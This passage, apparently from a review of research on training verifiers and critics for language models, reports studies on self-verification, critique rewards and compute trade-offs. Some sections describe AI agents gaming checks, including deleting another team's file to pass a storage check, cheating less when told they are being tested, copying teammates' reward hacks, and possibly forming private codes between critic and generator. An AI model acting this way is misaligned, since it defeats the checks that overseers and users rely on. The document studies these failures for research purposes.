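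Translation into formal language can go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone formalises the sequence problem but mistakenly asks for the largest integer that does not exceed the average of the first 2020 terms. Lean would then accept a valid proof that the answer to this different question is 1010.

Self-made problems avoid this difficulty during training, because the proposer's specification is the problem, so there is no original question to mistranslate. The difficulty returns when a person asks the trained model a question of their own.

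### Error messages for a privileged teacher

A reward of zero contains no information about why a program failed. The interpreter's error message often does. It may report, for example, that line 73 divided by zero, and give the input that caused this. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, used such messages as follows:

1. The model writes several programs for a problem, and the training software runs them against tests.
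2. A copy of the model serves as the privileged teacher. For each failed program, it reads the error message and, if there is one, a successful program from the same group.
3. The teacher computes its probability for each token of the failed program, and the model learns to match these probabilities.

Each token gets its own advantage, ln(teacher's probability / student's probability). In one example, the task was to list all numbers from 1 to n, and the model wrote "range(1, n + 1)", which in Python includes n. After the feedback "Don't include n", the teacher's probabilities differed from the student's mainly where the range needed to change.

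The error message comes from outside the model, but in this method it only informs the teacher. How the update changes each token depends on how well the model interprets the message. The method did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model.

The method did better with Qwen3-8B, raising accuracy on 131 competitive programming problems from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 48.3% when the teacher had both the output of the failed run and a successful program, 42.6% when it had only the program, and 39.9% when it had only the output.

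Error messages are especially useful when every attempt fails, since the model then learns nothing from GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues also trained the model on single problems so hard that 64 ordinary attempts had less than a 3% chance of solving them. Their method found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

The model was trained on the same 131 problems it was evaluated on, using half of each problem's tests, so its accuracy on them doesn't show how well it would do on new problems. In Adhinarta and colleagues' experiments, a similar teacher made models worse on new programming problems, while GRPO made them better.

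### Passing the check without doing the task

An incomplete set of tests can accept a wrong program by accident. *Agents*, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, can also pass a check by tampering with it or by doing something the user wouldn't want. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* of the security company Gray Swan includes a cheating rate, which is how often agents do this, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

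In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A check that measured only free space would have counted this as a success.

A low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was put in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark. Automated monitors can also miss cheating, so UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, treats its measured rates as lower bounds.

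Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, let agents see a record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, as did 34% of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. These agents weren't in training, but the result suggests a risk for methods like that of Hübotter and colleagues, which use a successful program as a reference. If that program passed the tests by cheating, the teacher would treat the cheat as a correct solution.

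### When experiments are slow

Running a short program takes seconds, but testing an idea in machine learning may require training a model. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict the results of such experiments. A critic reads a description of the task, the current solution and a proposed change, then predicts whether the change will improve the result, worsen it or make no difference. The labels came from about 28,000 completed experiments, so no person had to grade the critics.

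The critics first learned by imitating Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each proposed change, Gemini wrote eight critiques without knowing the result, and one with the correct verdict went into the training set. If all eight were wrong, Gemini got a hint and tried again, and if that failed too, Bai and colleagues gave it the correct verdict to explain. This happened in nearly a quarter of cases, which means many of the critiques justify a result that Gemini had failed to predict. Bai and colleagues then trained the critics with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts on other experiments.

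On about 1,500 test cases, a critic with 9 billion parameters was right 60.7% of the time and one with 35 billion was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini. That comparison is unfair to Gemini, because all eight of its first critiques had been wrong on about two-thirds of the cases. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a general-purpose judge, reached 58.1%, so the critics' real advantage may be only a few points.

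The effect of GRPO training depended heavily on how the critic had to reason. Training raised the 9B critic's accuracy from 55.6% to 60.7% when it had to compare the two solutions on a fixed list of criteria before giving a verdict. The accuracy of a version that could reason freely fell from 54.6% to 40.3%, as its analyses became shorter and more superficial.

Bai and colleagues then used the critics to train a model that proposes improvements. The critic judges each idea 16 times. If at least 13 verdicts agree, they determine the reward. Otherwise, the reward comes from running the real experiment. Only 36.3% of ideas needed an experiment, so a budget of 10,000 experiments lasted about 110 training steps instead of 40. The trained 9B proposer scored 25.2 on a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, compared with 19.6 when experiments had judged every idea. The comparison doesn't count the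 critics' computing power.

In tests, this rule sent about 70% of the critic's errors to an experiment. If the critic is wrong about a third of all ideas, roughly one in seven of the ideas that skip the experiment gets a wrong verdict. Random errors at that rate would mostly slow training. The greater danger is that the proposer learns to write ideas that the critic overrates. Bai and colleagues tested a more extreme version, in which the critic supplied every reward for up to 160 steps. The proposer's real results generally kept improving, but these results come from only two tasks.

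A critic can also continue to learn from the experiments that do run. In one version, a teacher model sees the measured scores, and the critic learns to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing them. This is similar to self-trained verification, but uses an experimental result instead of a reference solution. In a trial with four tasks and two sizes of critic, this method improved the final solutions in all eight cases, while using GRPO to reward the critic for correct verdicts helped in only four.

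### From checkable cases to uncheckable ones

A verifier trained on checkable cases would be most valuable where no check exists, for example on an informal argument that nobody knows how to formalise. The evidence that its skill would carry over is indirect. Bai and colleagues let critics choose which of 16 ideas to test. On 20 tasks that the critics hadn't trained on, the 9B critic raised the average score from 30.4 to 34.2. But the same model without critic training reached 32.5, and the new tasks were still machine-learning problems with measurable results.

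A developer can test whether the skill carries over by treating some checkable cases as if they were uncheckable. For example, a verifier could train on algebra proofs and then judge combinatorics proofs, which Lean would check afterwards to show which verdicts were right. If the verifier's true-positive and false-positive rates stay stable across several such changes of subject, that is some reason to trust it in the next subject, but not a strong one, because uncheckable cases differ systematically from checkable ones. They tend to be longer, vaguer or harder to formalise, and they may contain kinds of mistake that the verifier has never seen.

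Where a check is possible but takes a lot of resources, random audits provide better evidence than checking only when the critic is unsure. Bai and colleagues' rule runs experiments only in those cases, so the critic's confident mistakes go unnoticed. The developer could estimate how common those mistakes are by running experiments on a random sample of confident verdicts. If 300 such verdicts were all correct, the developer could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. That estimate would apply only to the kinds of idea in the sample, so the audits would have to continue as training changed what the proposer writes.

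## Can a verifier be trained by whether its critiques help?

A known answer or a test result can show whether a verdict was right, but not whether the accompanying critique was any good. DeepSeekMath-V2 relied on mathematicians to grade critiques. A developer could instead give the critique to the generator and check the revision, without anyone having to read the critique. If a wrong solution becomes correct, the critique was probably useful.

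The simplest reward of this kind is the change in correctness:

r = (correctness after revision) − (correctness before)

where a correct solution counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. On the sequence problem, there are four possible outcomes:

| First answer | Critique | Revised answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | Later terms enter more averages, so they need more weight | 1347 | +1 |
| 1347 | The weights are right, so keep the answer | 1347 | 0 |
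| 1010 | Check the arithmetic | 1010 | 0 |
| 1347 | The limit should be the plain average | 1010 | −1 |

The second critique is correct and the third is useless, but both earn a reward of 0. This makes approval a safe strategy. Suppose half of the first answers are correct, and a critic that objects to everything fixes 10% of the wrong ones and ruins 20% of the correct ones. Its average reward is −0.05, while a critic that approves everything earns 0.

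Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Critique-RL* when they trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on grade-school mathematics with a fixed generator. Under the reward above, the critic's feedback turned fewer correct solutions into wrong ones but fixed few additional wrong ones. They also tried a reward of 1 for fixing a wrong solution, 0.2 for a correct solution that stayed correct, and 0 for any wrong revision. This critic fixed more solutions but didn't learn to leave correct ones alone. Under each reward, the critic's verdicts improved on one kind of solution, correct or incorrect, and got worse on the other.

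Their solution trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic receives a reward only for correct verdicts. In the second, it receives 1 if the revision is correct and another 0.2 if its verdict is correct, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the first-stage model. The table compares this method with CTRL, from *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which bases the critic's reward only on the revision. The generator and critic each have 7 billion parameters.

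| Critic | Competition problems solved | Verdicts correct | Grade-school problems solved | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Two stages | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% |

On a set of multiple-choice problems, the advantage over CTRL was only 0.8 points. Revision rewards therefore seem to work best on top of verdict rewards. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic to help detect sarcasm in images with text, also combines both rewards. The two rewards in Critique-RL require a known answer for every training problem.

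### Crediting the critique

A generator sometimes fixes a mistake just because it gets another try. Suppose it succeeds 10% of the time after a useless critique and 30% of the time after a good one. If it revises once after each critique, the good one earns the higher reward in 27% of comparisons, the useless one does in 7%, and 66% are ties. Training on many comparisons still favours the good critique, but slowly. Several revisions per critique would give a clearer signal but use more computing power.

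GRPO helps a little here because it compares several critiques of the same solution and subtracts the group mean. This removes whatever improvement the generator would have made anyway, along with the "correctness before" term, which is the same for the whole group. Rewarding the change in correctness is then equivalent to rewarding a correct revision.

It is also hard to tell which part of a critique helped. CTRL first used a training method in which a second network predicts the reward as the critique is written. The predictions were unstable, which the paper attributes to a critique's value depending on several qualities at once, such as accuracy and completeness. CTRL then switched to GRPO, which doesn't need this network but gives every token of a critique the same credit.

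A critique can also earn the reward by stating the answer. A critic that saw the reference solution during training could write "the answer is 1347" and learn nothing that works on a new problem. Xi and colleagues' critic doesn't see the reference, so it would have to solve the problem first. That could still help a user, but the critic would then be a second solver rather than a checker. A developer could test for this by deleting any final answer from the critique before the generator reads it. Xi and colleagues' ablations don't include this test.

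### Judging the whole exchange

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) argue that a critique's value depends on the generator that uses it. They studied creative writing and research reports, which have no known answer. When they replaced an 8B critic with a 32B one, a language-model judge rated the critiques 0.13 points higher on a ten-point scale. But an 8B generator followed them less closely, and its revisions improved by only 0.09 points more. Giving the 32B critic's feedback to a 32B generator instead added 0.31 points.

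In one example, the 8B generator revised a martial-arts story. The 8B critic suggested adding a former rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and the generator mostly did so. The 32B critic suggested a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue, but the generator adopted only isolated pieces of it.

Their reward, *TAISCORE* (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), covers the whole exchange:

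1. The generator writes a response, and the critic writes four critiques of it.
2. The generator revises the response once for each critique.
3. A judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the instruction, the response, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique is valid, whether the generator followed it, whether the criticised aspect improved, and whether the critique and revision stay faithful to the instruction.
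4. The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which GRPO uses as the critic's reward.

The table shows scores on WritingBench, where the 8B generator's first responses averaged 72.3. For the last column, Kim and colleagues trained the generator to prefer its improved revisions to its first responses, then scored its new first responses.

| Source of the critique | After one revision | After training the generator |
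|---|---|---|
| No critique | 73.3 | – |
| TAISCORE critic, critique of a different response | 72.9 | – |
| Untrained 120B critic | 73.8 | 75.4 |
| 8B critic rewarded for critique quality | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| 8B critic rewarded for better revisions | 74.4 | 75.6 |
| 8B critic rewarded with TAISCORE | 75.1 | 76.0 |
| TAISCORE, critic and generator trained in turn | – | 76.7 |

About a third of the TAISCORE critic's gain after one revision also appears with no critique, so the credit problem is real. The poor result with mismatched critiques shows that the rest depends on the critique addressing the particular response. TAISCORE outperforms rewarding better revisions by only 0.7 points after one revision and 0.3 after training the generator.

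The last row adds three rounds of alternating training. Kim and colleagues attribute its result to the critic keeping up with the generator. But the alternating version also trains the generator on fresh responses in each round, whereas the row above uses responses from the original generator throughout. Running three rounds with a frozen critic would separate the two effects.

No person grades the critiques, so the method depends on the judge, which also picks the revisions that train the generator. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 exchanges. When Claude and the original judge each preferred one of two critiques of the same response, they agreed 77.9% of the time. But the exchanges came from an untrained critic, so this comparison doesn't test whether the trained critic had learned to exploit the judge. Human evaluation provides better evidence. On 50 writing prompts, annotators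 preferred the TAISCORE-trained generator to the original by 42 to 3, and preferred the generator from alternating training to the TAISCORE-trained one by 36 to 5.

### Learning when to accept criticism

A critique can help or harm only if the generator acts on it. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the generator's response to critiques. The model answers a science question, reads a stock comment that challenges, queries or supports the answer, and then answers again. The training software picks the comment at random, so its tone is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

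The reward is +1 when the answer goes from wrong to right, +0.6 when it stays right, −0.1 when it stays wrong and −1 when it goes from right to wrong. In a group with one of each outcome, GRPO's advantages are +1.15, +0.63, −0.30 and −1.48. If the reward depended only on the final answer, they would be +1, +1, −1 and −1, and making a right answer wrong would be penalized no more than leaving a wrong answer wrong.

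Averaged over three benchmarks, a 9B model's accuracy after the comment rose from 45.4% to 55.6%, and a 4B model's from 38.2% to 51.5%. Rewarding only the final answer left the 9B model at 45.0%. The four-outcome reward and its weighting raised its accuracy to 53.0%. The last 2.6 points came from a separately trained model that selects one of the candidate answers, so they aren't evidence for the reward.

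The scheme could encourage deliberate mistakes, because correcting a wrong first answer earns a higher reward than being right twice. Xu and colleagues weaken this incentive by concentrating training on the second answer. First-answer accuracy fell by 1.3 points for the 4B model and rose by 1.3 points for the 9B model, so there is no clear sign of deliberate mistakes.

ReCrit requires a judge that can reliably mark both answers right or wrong, so Xu and colleagues used questions with definite answers. ReCrit also doesn't train a critic. The stock comments contain no information about the question, so the improvement comes from the model rechecking its own work.

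### A coder and a critic that learn from the same tests

*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a critic alongside a model that writes programs. The critic learns from unit tests instead of revisions. It learns to predict whether each program will pass, score passing programs above failing ones, and name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a wrong import.

The critic's scores then adjust the coder's training. For each program in a group of eight, the new advantage is

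A + 0.5 · ρ · S

where A is the usual GRPO advantage from the tests and S is the critic's score, standardised within the group. The factor ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results. If the critic's scores are unrelated to the results, ρ is near zero and only the tests count.

If two of the eight programs pass, each failing program has an advantage of −0.58. If the critic scores one of them a standard deviation above average and ρ is 0.6, that program's advantage rises to −0.28. Training then discourages this near miss less than the other failures. But every token in the program still gets the same advantage, so the critic's diagnosis doesn't direct the update to the faulty line. If all eight programs fail, the test results provide no ranking to compare with the critic's, so the formula can't help with the hardest problems.

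Across six programming benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 48.3% after ExecuCritic training, compared with 44.9% after ordinary RLVR. On 300 real software issues, it resolved 18.3%, compared with 14.6%. These scores include up to three rounds in which the critic picks programs to run and comments on failures, so they don't measure single-attempt accuracy. When both systems could run only two programs per problem, ExecuCritic still led 45.8% to 43.2%. Removing the critic's scores from the coder's training lowered the average to 45.2%, and trusting them fully, with ρ fixed at 1, lowered it to 46.0%.

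The method needs a set of tests for every training problem. Its critic also starts from a few thousand examples, some with critiques by a stronger model.

### One model that solves and verifies

Two projects from 2025 used a simpler design, training a single model on both tasks. Like Chen and colleagues, both got their verification labels by comparing the model's solutions with known answers, and both rewarded only the verdict, not the critique.

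In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models this way. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows the accuracy a verifier would get by rejecting every solution, assuming few solutions have formatting errors, which count as a separate verdict.

| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained on both | Verifying, trained to solve | Verifying, trained on both | Rejecting everything |
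|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7B | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

Solving improved by about a point at most. Verification seems to have improved far more, but much of that gain could come from rejecting more solutions, since most of them were wrong. On average, the 1.5B model did no better than a verifier that rejects everything. The larger models beat that baseline, and all three models were well above it on MATH500, where more than half of the solutions were correct.

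Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, designed their reward to deal with this imbalance. In a group of eight solutions with two correct ones, accepting a correct solution earns 1.5 and rejecting a wrong one earns 0.5. A verifier that accepts everything then earns the same total, 3, as one that rejects everything. In general, the average reward per solution is

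2p(1 − p)(1 + J)

where p is the share of correct solutions and J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For a given group, the only way to earn more is to raise J. If all eight solutions are wrong, however, even a correct rejection earns nothing.

Across five benchmarks, their 1.5B model solved 56.6% of problems, compared with 52.9% after training only to solve. A 7B model solved 43.8%, compared with 43.0%. The 7B model judged 87.2% of its own MATH500 solutions correctly, up from 73.2% for the original model, but about 84% of those solutions were correct, so accepting all of them would have scored nearly as well. With 16 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, weighting votes by the verdicts raised the 1.5B model's score from 52.0% to 57.7%, but on the 2025 problems it lowered the 7B model's score from 21.7% to 19.0%.

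How a developer combines the two tasks also matters. Chen and colleagues compared the alternating training described earlier with a version that mixes solving and judging in every update. At 7B, mixing scored 37.2%, worse than training only to solve, and alternating was better than both. At the smaller sizes, mixing did no harm, but alternating was still better.

### When both sides adapt

A verifier has to keep up with the generator. When Liu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of solutions from another model instead of the model's own current ones, solving was unaffected but verification accuracy dropped considerably. Cao and He's coder also scored lower, 46.2% instead of 48.3%, when they trained the critic first and the coder afterwards. Verifier-in-the-loop training freezes the verifier, which avoids the risks of adapting both models together, but the verifier may fall behind.

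Adaptation can make a critic suit one generator better than others. Kim and colleagues trained three 8B critics, each for a different generator, and used each to train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained for Qwen3-8B raised that model's WritingBench score by 3.6 points. The critics trained for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B raised it by 2.8 and 2.3 points, less than the 3.1 from the much larger untrained critic. A developer who replaces the generator may therefore need to retrain the critic.

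Verdicts can also become one-sided. *Critique to Verify* (2025) describes reward hacking in a verifier trained on unequal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Training on equal numbers solved the problem. This failure can happen without a second model that adapts, but joint training makes it more likely because the share of correct solutions changes as the generator improves.

A critic and generator trained together could develop a private code, though none of these studies reports one. For example, the critic might learn to write "look again" when an answer is too low and "look once more" when it is too high, and the generator might learn to raise or lower its answer accordingly. Revisions would improve, but the critique would mean nothing to a person or another model. Kim and colleagues' critics remained useful to generators they hadn't trained with, which suggests that most of their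 advice was in ordinary language. But the generators were fixed while those critics trained, so the two couldn't have developed a code together. A better test would be to train them jointly, have another model paraphrase the critiques, and check whether the revisions still improve. Prover–verifier games, which train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check, address a related problem.

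The reward also doesn't reliably show whether the critic is improving. If the share of correct revisions rises from 40% to 60%, the critic may have improved, or the generator may need it less. A reward based on the change in correctness can fall while the critic improves, because a better generator leaves fewer mistakes to fix. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the critic's reward levelled off early while the solver was also learning. To find out whether the critic could do better, the researchers froze the solver and trained the critic with correct labels. When its reward depended on convincing a language-model judge of the right verdict, the critic kept improving, but slowly. None of this shows that a critic got worse during joint training, but the reward alone couldn't rule that out. Testing every version of the critic on the same fixed set of solutions would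 show whether it had.

Cao and He saw no reward hacking and think this may be because the tests keep correcting the critic. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), which trains one model to reason and criticise each step, also found none. Part of its evidence is that the model marked 23% of steps as wrong, close to the estimated true share of 19%. This match is weak evidence because a critic could mark the right number of steps and still pick the wrong ones.

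## Do the gains hold for larger models and other tasks, and how should compute be divided?

The main results on self-trained verification come from Qwen3-8B, and most of the other verifiers that learned without human grades have between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. Nearly all of these verifiers judged mathematics or code. Leading models are much larger and do many other kinds of work, so developers have to extrapolate from these results. The most useful evidence on size comes from larger models that judged solutions without any training in verification, which provides a baseline for such training to improve on.

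### Larger models and their own mistakes

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, which ranged from logic puzzles and mathematics to general knowledge. The models solved problems and judged solutions, writing out their reasoning before each verdict. A model judged its own solutions in *self-verification*, those of other models in its family (such as Qwen3) in *intra-family* verification, and those of models from other families in *cross-family* verification.

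Lu and colleagues' measure, *verifier gain*, is the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. With accept-or-reject verdicts, this amounts to Song and colleagues' generation–verification gap. Verifier gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if a user resampled until the verifier accepted a solution. Lu and colleagues checked this estimate by resampling up to ten times with 144 pairs of models, and it became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

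Larger models judged solutions more accurately overall and rejected fewer correct ones, but they often accepted a larger share of wrong ones. The models that solved the most problems were also the most likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or other models in their family, but they were slightly less likely than weaker models to accept wrong solutions from other families.

A high share of correct verdicts can hide this problem. Suppose 90% of a model's solutions are correct, and as a verifier it accepts all of those and 80% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 92% of the time, but its precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is only about 92%, less than two points above the 90% without checking.

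Lu and colleagues found that self-verification brought almost no gain in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, the strongest they tested. Judging answers from other models in the same family brought a little more, and judging answers from other families brought the most. Post-training, which teaches a base model to reason and follow instructions, widened the difference. It raised the Qwen3 models' problem-solving accuracy by 35 points and made them better judges of other families' answers, but it also made them accept more of their own mistakes.

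One likely reason is that a model tends to accept reasoning like its own. Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were and found that verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own. Another likely reason is that the stronger models had already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A second check would then find fewer errors, although a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

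The averages also compare different generators. When a large Qwen3 model judges itself, the solver is strong and its few mistakes are subtle. When it judges other families, many of the solvers are small and make more obvious mistakes, which leaves more room for verification to help. The similarity result may have the same weakness, since two accurate models write similar solutions partly because both are right. A fairer test would keep the generator fixed and compare two equally able verifiers, only one of which comes from the generator's family.

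A verifier that hasn't changed can also accept more of a stronger generator's wrong answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Iyengar found that the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Reward models, which give each solution a score, were also affected when the threshold for acceptance was fixed: 16 of 19 accepted more wrong answers from a 70B Llama model than from an 8B one. When the threshold was instead set for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. A developer may therefore be able to keep an old scoring verifier by resetting its threshold for the new generator, but this requires some solutions known to be correct.

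Self-trained verification pairs a generator with a verifier from the same family, the pairing in which untrained models gain least. That could be a reason to train a verifier from another family instead, at least for verdicts. The case is less clear for critiques, because Kim and colleagues' critics helped most when they had trained with the generator they advised.

### Combining weak verifiers

A developer can also reduce shared mistakes by consulting many verifiers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) built a system called Weaver from 33 language-model judges and reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. A plain average of their scores works poorly because the verifiers vary widely in quality, with the best and worst differing by up to 37.5 points when used alone to select answers. Weighting the verifiers by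 accuracy beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points, but learning the weights in the usual way requires many labelled solutions.

Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. In the simplest version, verifier i is right with probability aᵢ on any solution, and the verifiers make mistakes independently. Two of them then agree with probability

aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ)

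Suppose three verifiers all do better than chance. The first and second agree on 74% of solutions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Only accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, respectively, fit these figures, so they can be found without labels. Weaver estimates separate accuracies for correct and incorrect solutions, which also requires the overall share of correct solutions. It gets that share from labels on 1% of the problems.

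With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average, 14.5 points more than the generator's single attempts. This is about the level of o3-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, for which Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 86.7% in one place and 88.2% in another. They also trained a 400-million-parameter verifier on Weaver's scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut verification compute by up to 99.97%, so a small model can learn much of a group of large judges' ability to verify answers.

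Weaver's weak point is its assumption that verifiers make independent mistakes. Verifiers that make the same mistakes agree more often, and Weaver counts this agreement as evidence of accuracy. Using the judges in Weaver's public data, Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers convinced at least six of eight judges. In Iyengar's tests on MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judges chose. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Weaver score reached only about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call.

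### Why some tasks have little or no gap

The gains vary as much by task as by model. In Lu and colleagues' tests, verification helped most on mathematics and logic puzzles and least on general knowledge and specialist science. As in Song and colleagues' tests, the reason is that a remembered fact, unlike a Sudoku grid, can't be checked in a few steps.

A model may recompute an answer even when there is a shorter way to check it, and then it gets no benefit from the shortcut. A shortcut for checking the product of two matrices has been known since the 1970s, although Lu and colleagues write that there is none. One can test whether AB = C by picking a random column of numbers x and comparing A(Bx) with Cx. For ten-by-ten matrices, this takes 300 multiplications, while recomputing AB takes 1,000.

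For facts, the answer depends on how often they appeared in training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, each stated in ten differently worded sentences. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with more training. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the old answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

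Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Davidson and colleagues asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers since 2002. The models could neither produce nor recognise the answer for poorly documented events. They could recognise but not produce it for events with more coverage, and could do both for events with still more.

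This seems to conflict with the finding that models gain nothing from checking their own answers to trivia questions, but Davidson and colleagues mostly measured cases in which a user supplies the candidate answer. A model that checks its own attempts has to produce the right answer first. If it rarely does, most of the answers it accepts are likely to be wrong, even if it is good at recognising the right one. The ability to recognise facts would be more useful when the candidate answers come from elsewhere, such as a search engine.

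Facts that change cause a further problem. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with an updated version, the models began to give the new answer but, as verifiers, still accepted the old one as well.

In open-ended work, a model can have a clear preference and still be a poor judge. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standard it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models scored 65% on average in October 2026. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

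If such a model selected its own training examples, it would discard the better ones, so its gap would be negative. These are among the most capable models available, so size alone hasn't solved the problem. It is unclear whether a model favours its own work or the style of language models in general. Having each model compare other models' work with the same human work would help show which.

### Generator, verifier or more rounds?

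A developer with limited computing power can train the generator, train the verifier, or run the existing pair for more rounds. The best choice depends on where the system fails. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B found a correct answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems within 10,000 attempts, but a majority vote chose the correct answer to only about 43%. Most of the failures came from selecting the wrong answer, which a better verifier could reduce, though some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, better verdicts can't help, and the generator needs training or critiques that lead it to try a different approach.

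The options also differ in when the developer pays for them. Training costs a lot once, while extra rounds cost something on every problem. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, compared the two by using the same checks in both ways, without any known answers. Their training method works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each question.
2. It checks each solution in three ways. It guesses the question from the solution and compares the guess with the real question, then looks for false statements and faulty logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct.
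3. It repeats every check five times. A solution must pass all 15 verdicts.
4. The model learns to imitate the solutions that pass.

For the comparison, they left the model untrained and instead ran the same checks on each test problem. This took up to 168 model calls per problem, compared with one for the trained model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in two mathematics competitions.

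| Model | Competition | Before | After training | Checks on each test problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | AIME 2026 | 9.7 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HMMT 2025 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2026 | 59.3 | 69.3 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | HMMT 2025 | 39.3 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2026 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2025 | 42.3 | 48.7 | 47.0 |

Training did better in five of the six comparisons, but each competition has only 30 problems and most of the differences are small. Its main advantage is that it saves up to 167 model calls on each later problem. The mathematics training started from 53,125 questions and used up to 168 calls on each, or as many as 8.9 million in total. Training therefore starts to reduce the total number of calls after roughly 53,000 later problems, not counting the compute used to update the model. A company with millions of users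 would soon reach that number, so training makes more sense there than for a research group with one difficult problem.

The gains don't grow steadily with model size. In mathematics they averaged 3.2 points for the smallest model, 8.4 for the 4B model and about 4.6 for the 8B model. The 16.7-point gain in the paper's abstract is the sum of the 4B model's gains in the two competitions. Filtering was necessary in programming, where training on unchecked solutions made the 4B model worse.

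Qwen3 models gained a lot from checking themselves, whereas Lu and colleagues had found almost no gain. Stricter checks probably explain part of the difference. Lu and colleagues accepted a solution after one favourable verdict, while Lee and Liang required 15. With a simpler filter of five checks on whether the solution was correct, the 4B model's average gain fell from 8.4 to 4.9 points.

Wu and Raghunathan's results also favour training the generator when there are many problems to solve. After they trained it in the loop with a trained verifier, their generator did slightly better on its first attempt than the ordinary generator did after 20 rounds. It still improved with further rounds, so a developer can combine training with more rounds.

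Direct comparisons between training the generator and training the verifier are rare. The closest is the experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues, in which small models learned to solve problems about as well from judging as from solving.

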